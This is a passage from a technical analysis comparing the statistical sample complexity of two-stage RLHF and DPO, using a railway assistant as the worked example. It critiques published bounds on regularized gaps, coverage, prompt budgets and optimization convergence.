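If $d_P/(\beta n)$ and $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ measured the same kind of error, DPO would eventually overtake two-stage RLHF no matter how many features its policy had. Nika and colleagues draw this conclusion for large samples when the two dimensions are equal. The formulas imply a crossover for unequal dimensions too:

$$\frac{d_P}{\beta n}<\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n>\frac{d_P^2}{\beta^2 d_R}.$$

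For the railway assistant at $\beta=0.1$, this is $1{,}000^2/(0.01\times10)$, or ten million comparisons. With more comparisons than that, the formulas give a lower error for the method that estimates 100 times as many weights from the same labels, even though ten weights are enough to describe the reward.

When the reward model uses all 1,000 hidden-layer numbers, both methods return the same policy, but the formulas give different errors for it. With ten million comparisons, they give 0.01 for two-stage RLHF and 0.001 for DPO. Both figures describe the same policy, so the larger one must be a loose bound.

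### The fast rate for two-stage learning

The DPO bound starts from the identity $\mathcal G(\pi)=\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which holds for every policy. Nika and colleagues use it only for DPO, but applying it to two-stage RLHF gives a much better bound than theirs.

Suppose the second stage is exact and the policy class contains the optimum for the fitted reward, leaving aside any error from sampled prompts. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is then proportional to $\mu\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the error in the reward, and define a path of policies

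$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\mu(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)+t\,e(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

which runs from $\pi^*$ at $t=0$ to $\hat\pi$ at $t=1$. Differentiating the divergence along this path gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*)=\frac{t}{\beta^2}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big(e(x,y)\big).$$

The terms linear in $e$ cancel. Integrating and multiplying by $\beta$,

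$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 t\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big(e(x,y)\big)\,dt .$$

The regularized gap therefore depends on the square of the reward error. It contains a variance because adding the same amount to every response's reward does not change the gap.

For linear rewards, $e=\Delta^\top\phi$ with $\Delta=\hat\omega-\omega^*$. The features have length at most 1, so the variance is at most $\|\Delta\|_2^2$. The rest follows the DPO derivation, with reward features in place of policy features and $\lambda$ negligible:

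$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\|\Delta\|_2^2}{2\beta}\le\frac{\Lambda_R^2}{2\beta}\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_R+\lambda I}^2\lesssim\frac{\Lambda_R^2\,d_R}{\beta n}.$$

The large-sample calculation also applies to two-stage RLHF. Under the same conditions as before, it gives an expected regularized gap of about $d_R/(\beta n)$, compared with $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO.

The older derivation loses a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ at an identifiable step. It bounds the gap by $(\omega^*-\hat\omega)^\top v$, where $v$ is the difference in average features between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. This is still a good bound, because

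$$(\omega^*-\hat\omega)^\top v=\beta\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big],$$

which is about twice the true gap when the policies are close. The derivation then replaces the length of $v$ with its largest possible value, 2. But $v$ shrinks as the reward improves, because the two policies approach each other.

The earlier example with two responses shows the size of the loss. At $\beta=0.5$, the reward model fitted a difference of 0.41 where the true difference was 0.20, and the policy chose the better response 69% of the time instead of 60%. The regularized gap is 0.009. Multiplying the reward error by the change in probability gives 0.019. Replacing the actual change of 0.093 with its upper bound of 1 gives 0.2, more than 20 times the true gap.

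The slow bound also applies to DPO, since its policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The three-bracket argument then gives $\mathcal G(\tilde\pi)\lesssim\Lambda_P\sqrt{d_P/n}$, as long as the differences in implicit reward stay bounded. Apart from constants and coverage, each method thus has a regularized gap of at most

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac dn},\ \frac{d}{\beta n}\right\},$$

with $d=d_R$ for two-stage RLHF and $d=d_P$ for DPO. The fast rate becomes the smaller one once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.1$ that takes 1,000 comparisons for the ten-score reward and 100,000 for the policy.

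| Comparisons, at $\beta=0.1$ | Two-stage RLHF | DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000010 | 0.0010 | 100 |

At the supposed crossover of ten million comparisons, the bound for two-stage RLHF is 100 times smaller than the bound for DPO. More data widens the gap at first and never closes it.

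### Fast rates in the literature

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove the same quadratic dependence on reward error for general reward classes. (The equality in their Lemma 3.9 is missing a factor between 0 and 1, but the upper bound they derive from it is correct.) They attribute the slow rates in earlier work on KL-regularized RLHF to the decomposition that Nika and colleagues use, which treats the problem as if it had no KL penalty.

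They also prove a lower bound for learning from Bradley–Terry comparisons. Let $\mathcal N$ be the covering number of the reward class, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in the class to within $\varepsilon$. For $\beta<1/4$ and $\varepsilon<1/256$, any algorithm needs at least of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

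comparisons to reach a regularized gap of $\varepsilon$ on some problem. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ is $d_R$ times a logarithmic factor. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the smaller of $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and $d_R/(\beta n)$, the same two rates as above. The hard problem may have very poor coverage, however, with a coverage coefficient as large as $\mathcal N$ itself, so the result does not show that every well-covered problem is this difficult.

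Their matching upper bound requires two rounds of human labels. People first compare answers from the reference policy. The company fits a reward, optimizes an intermediate policy against it, and then asks people to compare that policy's answers. To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, the rounds need about

$$\frac{c_{\max}\,d_R}{\beta^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{d_R}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, apart from logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward. The coefficient $c_{\max}$ measures coverage in the reference policy's answers and can be as low as order $d_R$ when those answers are well spread. For the railway assistant at $\beta=0.1$, that makes roughly 10,000 comparisons in the first round and, for a gap of 0.001, 100,000 in the second. Poor coverage raises the cost of the first round only.

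If a company cannot collect a second round of data, the sample size it needs depends less favorably on coverage. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) adapt the 2024 analysis to a fixed dataset and get a sample size of order $c_{\max}\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$. For linear rewards this agrees with the bound derived above, because $c_{\max}$ is at most of order $\Lambda_R^2$.

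Their own method lowers each estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. The sample size it needs then depends on coverage of the optimal policy's responses instead of every possible response. They also prove a lower bound proportional to a related measure of coverage, so no method can avoid this dependence altogether. They obtain similar fast rates for pairwise comparisons. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the optimal policy as necessary and sufficient for learning in this setting.

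These papers analyze methods that estimate a reward, so they do not establish the DPO rate. They confirm that a $1/n$ rate comes from measuring the loss with the KL penalty, and that methods with a reward model can achieve it.

### What the minimax lower bound covers

The suboptimality gap, however, leaves out the penalty. The minimax lower bound of Zhu and colleagues on this gap, of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d_R/n}$, applies to every method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO with any $\beta$.

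Theorem 4.2 of Nika and colleagues is compatible with this only because its $1/n$ term describes the regularized gap, $G-D$. On the hardest problems the two results together require

$$D(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}-\mathcal G(\tilde\pi)$$

for some constant $c$. If the regularized gap falls as $1/n$, then $D$ has to make up the rest of the loss.

Suppose a prompt has two answers whose rewards differ by 0.02, the reference policy chooses them equally often, and people compare them 10,000 times. The standard error of the fitted difference is also 0.02. A policy that always picks the answer with the higher fitted reward has about a 16% chance of picking the worse one, so its expected loss is 0.0032. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal regularized policy picks the better answer only 55% of the time, and errors in the estimate hardly change that rate. The learned regularized policy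 has a regularized gap of about 0.0005 but loses about 0.009 of true reward, nearly all of which is $D$.

With a million comparisons, the barely detectable difference falls to 0.002. On this harder problem, the regularized gap falls to 0.000005, a hundredth of its earlier value. The expected loss of the policy that always picks the higher fitted reward falls to 0.00032, a tenth of its earlier value, which is the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Two-stage RLHF and DPO both show this pattern because, with two answers to one prompt, they fit the same single number.

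The lower bound in Theorem 4.1 therefore does not hold as Nika and colleagues state it. They apply a lower bound on the whole gap $G$ to $G-D$. At a fixed $\beta$ and with bounded coverage numbers, the fast rate implies that $G-D$ eventually falls below any constant multiple of $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. The upper bound remains correct. The original comparison thus compares a worst-case loss of true reward for two-stage RLHF with only part of the loss for DPO.

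### Letting β shrink with the sample

Nika and colleagues try to put the methods on the same scale by choosing $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for DPO. This is equivalent to $n=d_P/\beta^2$, where DPO's fast and slow bounds coincide, so the fast rate gives no advantage at the recommended $\beta$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) finds the same behavior when the penalty uses the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, with lower bounds that return to the slow rate when regularization is weak.

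The choice of $\beta$ also conflicts with the limit $B$ on the length of the policy weights. The implicit reward difference between two answers is $\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)^\top\bar\psi$. Both weight vectors have length at most $B$ and $\bar\psi$ has length at most 2, so this difference is at most $4\beta B$. If $B$ stays fixed as $\beta$ falls, the policy class can express only smaller reward differences.

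When $B=5$ and there are 10,000 comparisons, the recommended $\beta$ is 0.32, and the policy class allows reward differences of up to 6.3. With ten million comparisons, $\beta$ is 0.01 and the limit falls to 0.2, so no policy in the class can represent a correct refund answer as worth 1 more than a wrong one. For a true difference of 1, the limit rules out the optimal regularized policy once $n$ exceeds $16B^2d_P$, or 400,000 comparisons. Theorem 4.2 does not apply above that number because its realizability assumption fails.

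DPO then tends towards a cruder estimate. When $\beta B$ is small, the logistic loss is almost linear:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\approx\log2-\frac\beta2(\theta-\theta_\mu)^\top\bar m,\qquad \bar m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bar\psi_i .$$

Its minimizer is $\theta=B\bar m/\|\bar m\|_2$, which points along the average difference between winning and losing answers. This average depends on how much each feature varies in the data as well as on what people value. If two uncorrelated features matter equally to passengers, but one has nine times the mean squared difference between compared answers, that feature receives about nine times the weight. Under the recommended tuning with fixed $B$, collecting more comparisons eventually moves DPO closer to this biased estimate.

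A fixed $B$ also restricts the second stage of RLHF, because no policy in the class can give one answer odds above $e^{2B}$ over another, but it does not distort the fitted reward, whose weights have their own limit $F$.

The alternative is to let $B$ grow in proportion to $1/\beta$, so that $\beta B$ stays constant. Writing $w=\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)$ turns DPO into a logistic regression for $w$ that no longer contains $\beta$ (apart from small changes in the constraint on $w$). The labels determine the implicit reward to within order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ however small $\beta$ is. DPO's slow bound then gives

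$$G(\tilde\pi)\lesssim\beta K+\Lambda_P\sqrt{\frac{d_P}{n}},$$

where $K$ is again the divergence of the best unregularized policy from the reference policy. DPO can therefore take $\beta$ towards zero, just as two-stage RLHF can. The argument that it cannot do so relies on using only $d_P/(\beta n)$, a bound that grows without limit as $\beta$ falls although the regularized gap itself does not.

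Some constants in Nika and colleagues' bounds become enormous if $B$ grows. Their bound for problems with many decisions contains a factor of order $e^{3B'}$, where $B'$ is the limit on the weights. At $B'=1/\beta$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about $10^{13}$. It is avoidable because the loss and its curvature depend on the weights only through their product with $\beta$.

The lower bound on DPO's regularized gap, however, can become almost zero. It contains the constant $\kappa$, which the proof bounds using the smallest probability that any policy in the class gives to a response. With weights of length up to $1/\beta$, this probability can be as low as order $e^{-2/\beta}$, or about $2\times10^{-9}$ at $\beta=0.1$. The weak bound partly reflects how the policy behaves, because when it nearly always chooses the same answer, a reward error too small to change that choice causes very little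 loss.

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) study how the shape of the loss affects direct methods. Their bound worsens as the loss becomes flatter. In log-ratio units, the curvature of DPO's loss at the edge of the range $[-R,R]$ is $\beta^2\sigma'(\beta R)$. The factor $\beta^2$ is the usual one from converting rewards into policy weights, and $\sigma'(\beta R)$ is stable if $\beta R$ is. In a summarization experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that a squared loss produced better policies than DPO's logistic loss, which they attribute to the squared loss's better curvature.

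Engineers can clip or rescale a reward model's scores to a known range, as Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out, but a policy class has no natural limit on its implicit rewards. If rewards can differ by 5 instead of 1, the inverse slope of the sigmoid at that difference rises from about 5 to 150. A DPO guarantee without a tight limit on implicit rewards can therefore be much worse than one would expect from its dimension alone.

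### When coverage matters more than dimension

The fast bounds contain $\Lambda_R^2d_R$ for two-stage RLHF and $\Lambda_P^2d_P$ for DPO. At the lowest possible coverage numbers, the bounds for the railway assistant differ by a factor of $(1{,}000/10)^2=10{,}000$, while the factor in the large-sample calculation is 100.

A large enough $\Lambda_R$ reverses the order of the bounds. With $d_R=10$ and $d_P=1{,}000$, this happens when $\Lambda_R$ exceeds $10\Lambda_P$. Sometimes the reversal reflects only how the reward features are scaled. If an engineer divides the politeness score by 1,000 and multiplies its weight by 1,000, every reward stays the same (provided $F$ allows the larger weight), but $\Lambda_R$ may rise a thousandfold.

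A better measure compares how much the features vary in the labelled pairs with how much they vary in the answers that the finished assistant gives. Let $H_R$ be the covariance of the reward features under the optimal regularized policy, computed for each prompt and then averaged. When reward differences are small and the sample is large, the covariance of $\hat\omega$ is about $4\Sigma_R^{-1}/n$, and the integral for the regularized gap gives

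$$\mathbb E[\mathcal G(\hat\pi)]\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\cdot\frac4n\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_R^{-1}H_R)=\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{\beta n},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_R^{-1}H_R).$$

The same formula applies to DPO with policy features. If the pairs come from the optimal policy, $\Sigma_R=2H_R$ and $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals the ordinary dimension. Otherwise, a direction adds more than 1 to $d_{\text{eff}}$ if the features vary more along it in the assistant's answers than in the training pairs, and less than 1 if they vary less. Rescaling a feature does not change $d_{\text{eff}}$.

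For direct methods, Agarwal and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of a similar ratio of covariance matrices. The coefficient in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues is even closer. For linear rewards, it is the average of $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ over the optimal policy's responses.

Suppose the railway's reference policy mentions the refund rule in one answer in 1,000, while the optimal policy mentions it half the time. The variance of a mention is then about 0.001 in the reference answers and 0.25 in the optimal ones, so this direction counts as about 250. If every other direction counts as 1, the effective dimension is 259 for two-stage RLHF and 1,249 for DPO. The ratio is about 5 instead of 100, because both methods estimate the value of a mention poorly when people rarely see one.

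Coverage can also help DPO. Suppose the company adds pairs that differ in the 990 directions that do not affect the reward, such as grammar and language, until those directions vary 100 times as much in the training pairs as in the assistant's answers. Together, they then add only 9.9 to DPO's effective dimension. The other ten directions still add 1 each, so the effective dimension is about 20 and DPO needs only twice as many comparisons as two-stage RLHF.

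When both methods use the same pairs and the span condition holds, two-stage RLHF's effective dimension is never larger than DPO's, because DPO has to estimate every reward direction that two-stage RLHF does. The order can reverse if the datasets differ. For example, if only one in 10,000 answers from the reference policy mentions the refund rule, that direction contributes 2,500 to two-stage RLHF's effective dimension. Two-stage RLHF trained on those answers would have a larger error than DPO trained on the same number of pairs from a near-optimal policy, where DPO's effective dimension is 1,000.

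### Rates on the same scale

Shi and colleagues avoid the mismatch in one comparison by measuring the squared error in fitted rewards for both methods. The table extends this comparison to the other measures of loss. It leaves out constants, logarithms and coverage, treats $K$ as a constant, and assumes that both classes are realizable and that implicit reward differences stay bounded. The first four rows give upper bounds. The last row applies to any method, so it remains open how much true reward DPO must lose because of the extra policy dimension.

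| Quantity | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of fitted reward differences | $d_R/n$ | $d_P/n$ |
| Regularized gap, for any $\beta$ | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ |
| Regularized gap, for fixed $\beta$ and large $n$ | $d_R/(\beta n)$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| Suboptimality gap, with $\beta$ no larger than $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ or $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ respectively | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ |
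| Minimax lower bound on the suboptimality gap | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ |

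## What the policy-optimization stage costs in samples

The rates compared so far assume that the second stage of RLHF is exact, but that stage sets all $d_P$ policy weights from a finite sample of prompts. If that sample has to grow with $d_P$, two-stage RLHF also needs more data as the policy dimension increases, in the form of prompts instead of labels.

Zhu and colleagues do not count the samples needed for policy optimization. They assume a policy that is greedy with respect to the learned reward, and in their conclusion they call for a theory that also covers fine-tuning. Nika and colleagues include the policy-optimization stage, and their sample requirement for it does not depend on $d_P$.

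### The sampled objective

Given prompts $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the second stage maximizes

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathcal V^\pi_{\hat r}(x_i),$$

where $\mathcal V^\pi_{\hat r}(x)$ is the KL-regularized objective for a single prompt.

The proof of the two-stage bound dropped a bracketed term that compares two policies under the fitted reward, because the term is never positive when the second stage is exact. With sampled prompts it can be positive, but it is at most the shortfall of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ against $\pi^*_{\hat r}$, the best policy for the fitted reward. If the policy class contains $\pi^*_{\hat r}$, then $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ on the sampled prompts. The shortfall is therefore at most the sum of two gaps, one for each policy, between its value on the sampled prompts and its true value.

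Lemma A.2 of Nika and colleagues bounds these two differences by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{m}}\ \text{ for }\pi^*_{\hat r},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{(1+\beta(2B+\log Y))\log(4/\delta)}{m}}\ \text{ for }\hat\pi,$$

where $Y$ is the number of possible responses. (They write $n$ for $m$.) Both come from Hoeffding's inequality, which keeps the average of $m$ independent bounded quantities within about their range divided by $\sqrt m$ of its expectation.

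The first bound is valid if the prompts are independent of the fitted reward, which Remark 5.2 ensures by assuming separate data for the two stages. The value of $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ at a prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$, computed with $\hat r$, and it lies between 0 and 1. Without independence, one could use a bound that holds for every reward in the class. Because the fitted reward has only $d_R$ weights, this would add only a term of order $\sqrt{d_R/m}$, which for $m=n$ is no larger than the error from the labels.

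The second bound has a more serious problem. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy fixed before anyone draws the prompts, whereas training picks $\hat\pi$ because it scores well on these particular prompts. Separate data for the two stages does not help, since $\hat\pi$ depends on the second-stage prompts however the company fitted the reward. (The factor $1+\beta(2B+\log Y)$ also belongs outside the square root, because Hoeffding's bound is proportional to the range. The $\log Y$ is unnecessary when $\mu$ is log-linear, since no log-ratio then exceeds $4B$.)

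A simple example contradicts the lemma. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely questions, each with one right answer (reward 1) and one wrong answer (reward 0). The reference policy picks each answer with probability 1/2, $\beta=0.1$, and the reward model is perfect. One feature describes the reward. The policy has a separate feature and weight for each question, so $d_P=100{,}000$. Each question's feature is 1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one.

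A random sample of 100,000 prompts misses about 37% of the questions. On the sampled questions, training reaches the optimal regularized value of 0.93. If training leaves the remaining weights at their reference values, the missed questions have a value of 0.5. The true average is then 0.77, 0.16 below the sampled average. At $\delta=0.05$, and with the smallest $B$ that admits the optimal policy, the bound on this difference in Lemma A.2 is only 0.12.

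### A bound for every policy at once

The usual repair is a bound that holds simultaneously for every policy training could return. Cover the ball of permitted weights with a grid of spacing $\epsilon$, which takes about $(3B/\epsilon)^{d_P}$ points. Apply Hoeffding's inequality at each point, and divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among them. The term $\log(1/\delta)$ then becomes

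$$d_P\log\frac{3B}{\epsilon}+\log\frac1\delta,$$

and the sampling error is of order $\sqrt{d_P/m}$, apart from logarithms and the range of the values. The whole two-stage bound becomes

$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\lesssim\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{d_P}{m}}.$$

The policy dimension has returned, but it is divided by the number of prompts, which need no human labels.

Losses of this size can occur when the policy class lacks the optimum for the learned reward. Suppose the policy's features include the route a passenger asks about but not whether the ticket is refundable, while the reward model's features include both. On each of 1,000 routes, one answer is right for 60% of questions and another for the remaining 40%. With a small $\beta$, the best available policy gives the majority answer on every route. A training sample of 10,000 prompts has about ten questions per route, and the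 wrong answer has the majority in about 27% of such groups of ten (counting half of the ties). Each mistake lowers the reward by 0.2, so the average loss is 0.05. With a million prompts, a 60–40 split is unmistakable, but splits closer than about 52–48 are still hard to detect. The largest imbalance that is hard to detect is proportional to one over the square root of the number of prompts per weight, which gives $\sqrt{d_P/m}$.

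This is a worst case over problems. For a fixed $\beta$, if the objective curves downwards in every direction around the best available policy, the loss usually falls as $d_P/m$ once $m$ is large.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses algorithmic stability to obtain a bound with no dimension in its rate. If replacing one prompt barely changes the trained policy, the policy cannot have adapted much to any single prompt. For linear rewards, and under a condition on feature coverage, the bound on the suboptimality gap is of order $1/\sqrt m$, though the constant may still depend on the dimension. If coverage means that the features vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, that amount is at most $1/d_P$, like the curvature constant $\kappa$ in the lower bound for DPO.

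### When the prompts determine the policy

The extra term can be zero if the policy class contains $\pi^*_{\hat r}$. On the sampled prompts, a policy's shortfall from the best possible value is $\beta$ times its average divergence from $\pi^*_{\hat r}$. Because the class contains $\pi^*_{\hat r}$, the smallest possible divergence is zero, and exact training reproduces $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ on every sampled prompt. Whether it does so on other prompts depends on how many of the policy's weights the sample determines.

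For any two responses to a sampled prompt, the trained weights satisfy

$$\beta(\hat\theta-\theta_\mu)^\top\big(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big)=\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2).$$

This is a linear equation in the weights, and the reward model gives the right side exactly. Once the sample supplies $d_P$ linearly independent equations, they determine all the weights, and $\hat\pi$ equals $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ even on prompts not used in training. More prompts would not improve $\hat\pi$, because the remaining error comes entirely from the reward model, as the original two-stage bound describes.

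DPO works with the same left side, but a person's verdict on which answer is better replaces the reward difference. One verdict reveals little about the size of the difference and is often wrong, so DPO has to average many of them for each weight. The second stage of RLHF has as many weights to set but no noise to average out. For the railway assistant, 1,000 independent pairs of scored answers are enough to set the policy's 1,000 weights. (If the engineers know the matrix $M$ that links the two sets of features, they can compute the policy weights without any prompts.)

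Some weights may matter only for rare questions, so that 1,000 pairs from ordinary prompts miss them. A counting argument limits the harm. Draw one more prompt, making $m+1$, and call a prompt informative if it yields an equation that the other $m$ prompts do not imply. At most $d_P$ of the prompts can be informative, because one such equation from each would form a linearly independent set. The new prompt is equally likely to be any of the $m+1$, so

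$$\Pr(\text{the new prompt is informative})\le\frac{d_P}{m+1}.$$

On every other prompt, the policy already equals $\pi^*_{\hat r}$. For any distribution of prompts, the expected loss from sampling is therefore at most $d_P/(m+1)$ times the largest possible loss on one prompt. In the example with 100,000 separate questions, $d_P/(m+1)$ is nearly 1, and the actual share of missed questions is 37%.

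Language models satisfy the premise only approximately. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent the soft value of every partial answer exactly. When it can't, the equations conflict, and the best compromise depends on which prompts are in the sample.

### The railway company's prompt budget

With 10,000 comparisons, the term from the labels, $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, is 0.032. The worst-case term from the prompts matches it when

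$$\sqrt{\frac{d_P}{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m=n\,\frac{d_P}{d_R},$$

which is one million prompts. The table gives the added term for several sample sizes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Prompts | Worst case, $\sqrt{d_P/m}$ | Optimum in the policy class, at most $d_P/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
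| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.0010 |

Splitting one dataset into two batches, as Remark 5.2 suggests, keeps the rate in $n$ but changes the comparison of dimensions. If the company fits the reward to 5,000 comparisons and trains the policy on the other 5,000 prompts, the reward term is 0.045 and the policy term is 0.45. DPO's term with all 10,000 comparisons is 0.32, so two-stage RLHF loses its advantage in the worst case. The split also wastes half of the labels, since policy training doesn't use them. Fitting the reward to all 10,000 comparisons and reusing their prompts for policy training would be better, but the worst-case term would then be 0.32, the same as DPO's.

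The advantage returns if the company has many more prompts than labels. A railway can take a million questions from its enquiry logs without staff having to compare any answers. It must still generate and score answers to all of them, and the questions must resemble those that passengers will ask later. A hospital that wants an assistant for a rare disease may not have a million suitable questions, in which case it would have to rely on its prompts being enough to determine the policy.

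At a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, the fast rate gives a label term of $d_R/(\beta n)=0.01$ for the regularized gap. Reducing the prompt term to 0.01 as well takes 100,000 prompts if the policy class contains the optimum, and ten million in the worst case.

Work on reinforcement learning with repeated interaction counts human comparisons and episodes separately. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses a standard learning algorithm and collects human comparisons only for trajectories whose reward is still uncertain given earlier answers. The number of such trajectories is at most the eluder dimension of the reward class, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of cases in which each reward is not yet predictable from the previous ones. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order $d_R$, up to a logarithmic factor. People compare each of these trajectories repeatedly with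 a fixed one, and the number of repeats grows as one over the square of the permitted reward error. The algorithm needs as many episodes as it would with known rewards, and this number depends on how difficult it is to find a good policy.

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) describes a policy-gradient method that learns a reward, then runs $T$ iterations of policy evaluation and improvement before querying people again. Human queries make up about $1/T$ of all samples. With $T=100$, the method uses about 100 samples per human query, the same ratio as the railway's million prompts to 10,000 comparisons.

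### Optimization steps

Training can reuse the same prompts, so additional steps do not require more prompts. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, reducing the error by a factor of $e$ takes 10,000 steps for the reward fit and 100,000 for DPO, according to the gradient-descent rates of Nika and colleagues (Theorems 5.1 and 5.3). Theorem 5.2 gives a much faster rate for the second stage of RLHF, $e^{-(t-1)}/\beta$, which shrinks by the same factor at every step.

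The update behind Theorem 5.2 is a version of natural policy gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta'\left(\Psi_m\Psi_m^\top\right)^\dagger\nabla_\theta\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathcal V^{\pi_\theta}_{\hat r}(x_i)\right)\Bigg|_{\theta=\theta_t},$$

where the columns of $\Psi_m$ are the policy features of every response to every sampled prompt. The extra matrix corrects for features that vary by different amounts or move together. The gradient is exact, so each step sums over all $mY$ prompt–response pairs.

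The main text omits a constant that changes the result. With the largest permitted step size, the detailed version in Appendix E has $e^{-C(t-1)}$, where

$$C=\frac1Y\exp\left(-\frac1\beta-4\left(B+\frac1\beta\right)\sqrt Y\right).$$

Even for two responses with $\beta=B=1$, $C$ is about $2\times10^{-6}$, so the guarantee needs about 440,000 steps to reduce the error by a factor of $e$. For five responses, $\beta=0.1$ and $B=16$, $C$ is about $10^{-106}$. Each step shrinks the error by at least a fraction equal to the smallest probability the policy gives to any response, and the proof guarantees only a tiny lower bound on that probability. Actual training may be much faster, but Theorem 5.2 does not establish the rate in the main text.

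The theorem also requires $\Psi_m$ to have full column rank. This matrix has $d_P$ rows and $mY$ columns, so the condition implies

$$mY\le d_P.$$

The theorem covers at most 200 prompts for the railway assistant, which has five candidate answers per question. It doesn't cover free text, because even a single prompt has far more than 1,000 possible answers, which violates the theorem's condition.

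In this regime, where $mY\le d_P$, the worst-case sampling term gives no useful bound, because $\sqrt{d_P/m}$ is at least $\sqrt Y$ and the largest possible loss of reward is 1. The sampled prompts also cannot determine the policy if all $d_P$ weights affect its behavior. Each prompt supplies at most $Y-1$ independent equations, so fixing every weight requires $m(Y-1)\ge d_P$, which is impossible when $mY\le d_P$. The optimization theorem therefore applies where the policy can fit its sampled prompts perfectly and still behave badly on others. Nika and colleagues nevertheless add the theorem's error to the $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ rate to obtain their bound for approximate optimization.

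According to Remark 5.1, the rank condition is not restrictive because engineers can always choose other features that satisfy it. They would need at least $mY$ features, or 50,000 for 10,000 prompts with five answers each. That would raise the policy dimension fiftyfold and increase the number of equations needed to determine the weights.

Convergence also holds under the weaker condition that the policy class contains $\pi^*_{\hat r}$. The policy's remaining error, expressed in rewards, then stays within the span of the policy features, and each step still shrinks the part of that error that affects the policy's choices. The speed of convergence depends on how the features are arranged and on the smallest response probability. Under this condition, $m$ can be large enough for the prompts to determine the policy.

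### Noise from sampled responses

A language model cannot sum over every possible answer, so training estimates each prompt's value from $K$ sampled answers, called rollouts. For a policy fixed in advance, let $s_x^2$ be the variance of the value between prompts and $s_y^2$ the average variance between answers to the same prompt. The estimate has variance

$$\frac{s_x^2}{m}+\frac{s_y^2}{mK}.$$

More answers per prompt reduce only the second part. Suppose the railway company can generate 100,000 answers, with $s_x=0.2$ and $s_y=0.3$. One answer to each of 100,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.001, while 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts give 0.006.

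*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also bounds the error from prompts and rollouts separately from the errors due to a shifted reward and a clipped KL penalty. The prompt part falls as $1/\sqrt m$ and does not depend on $K$. The penalty adds its own noise. When training clips the log-ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the penalty can vary by $2\beta\tau$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=5$ this is 1, as wide as the whole range of rewards. If the policy was trained on the sampled prompts and answers, any such bound must also hold for every policy that training might have returned, so the bound can depend on $d_P$.

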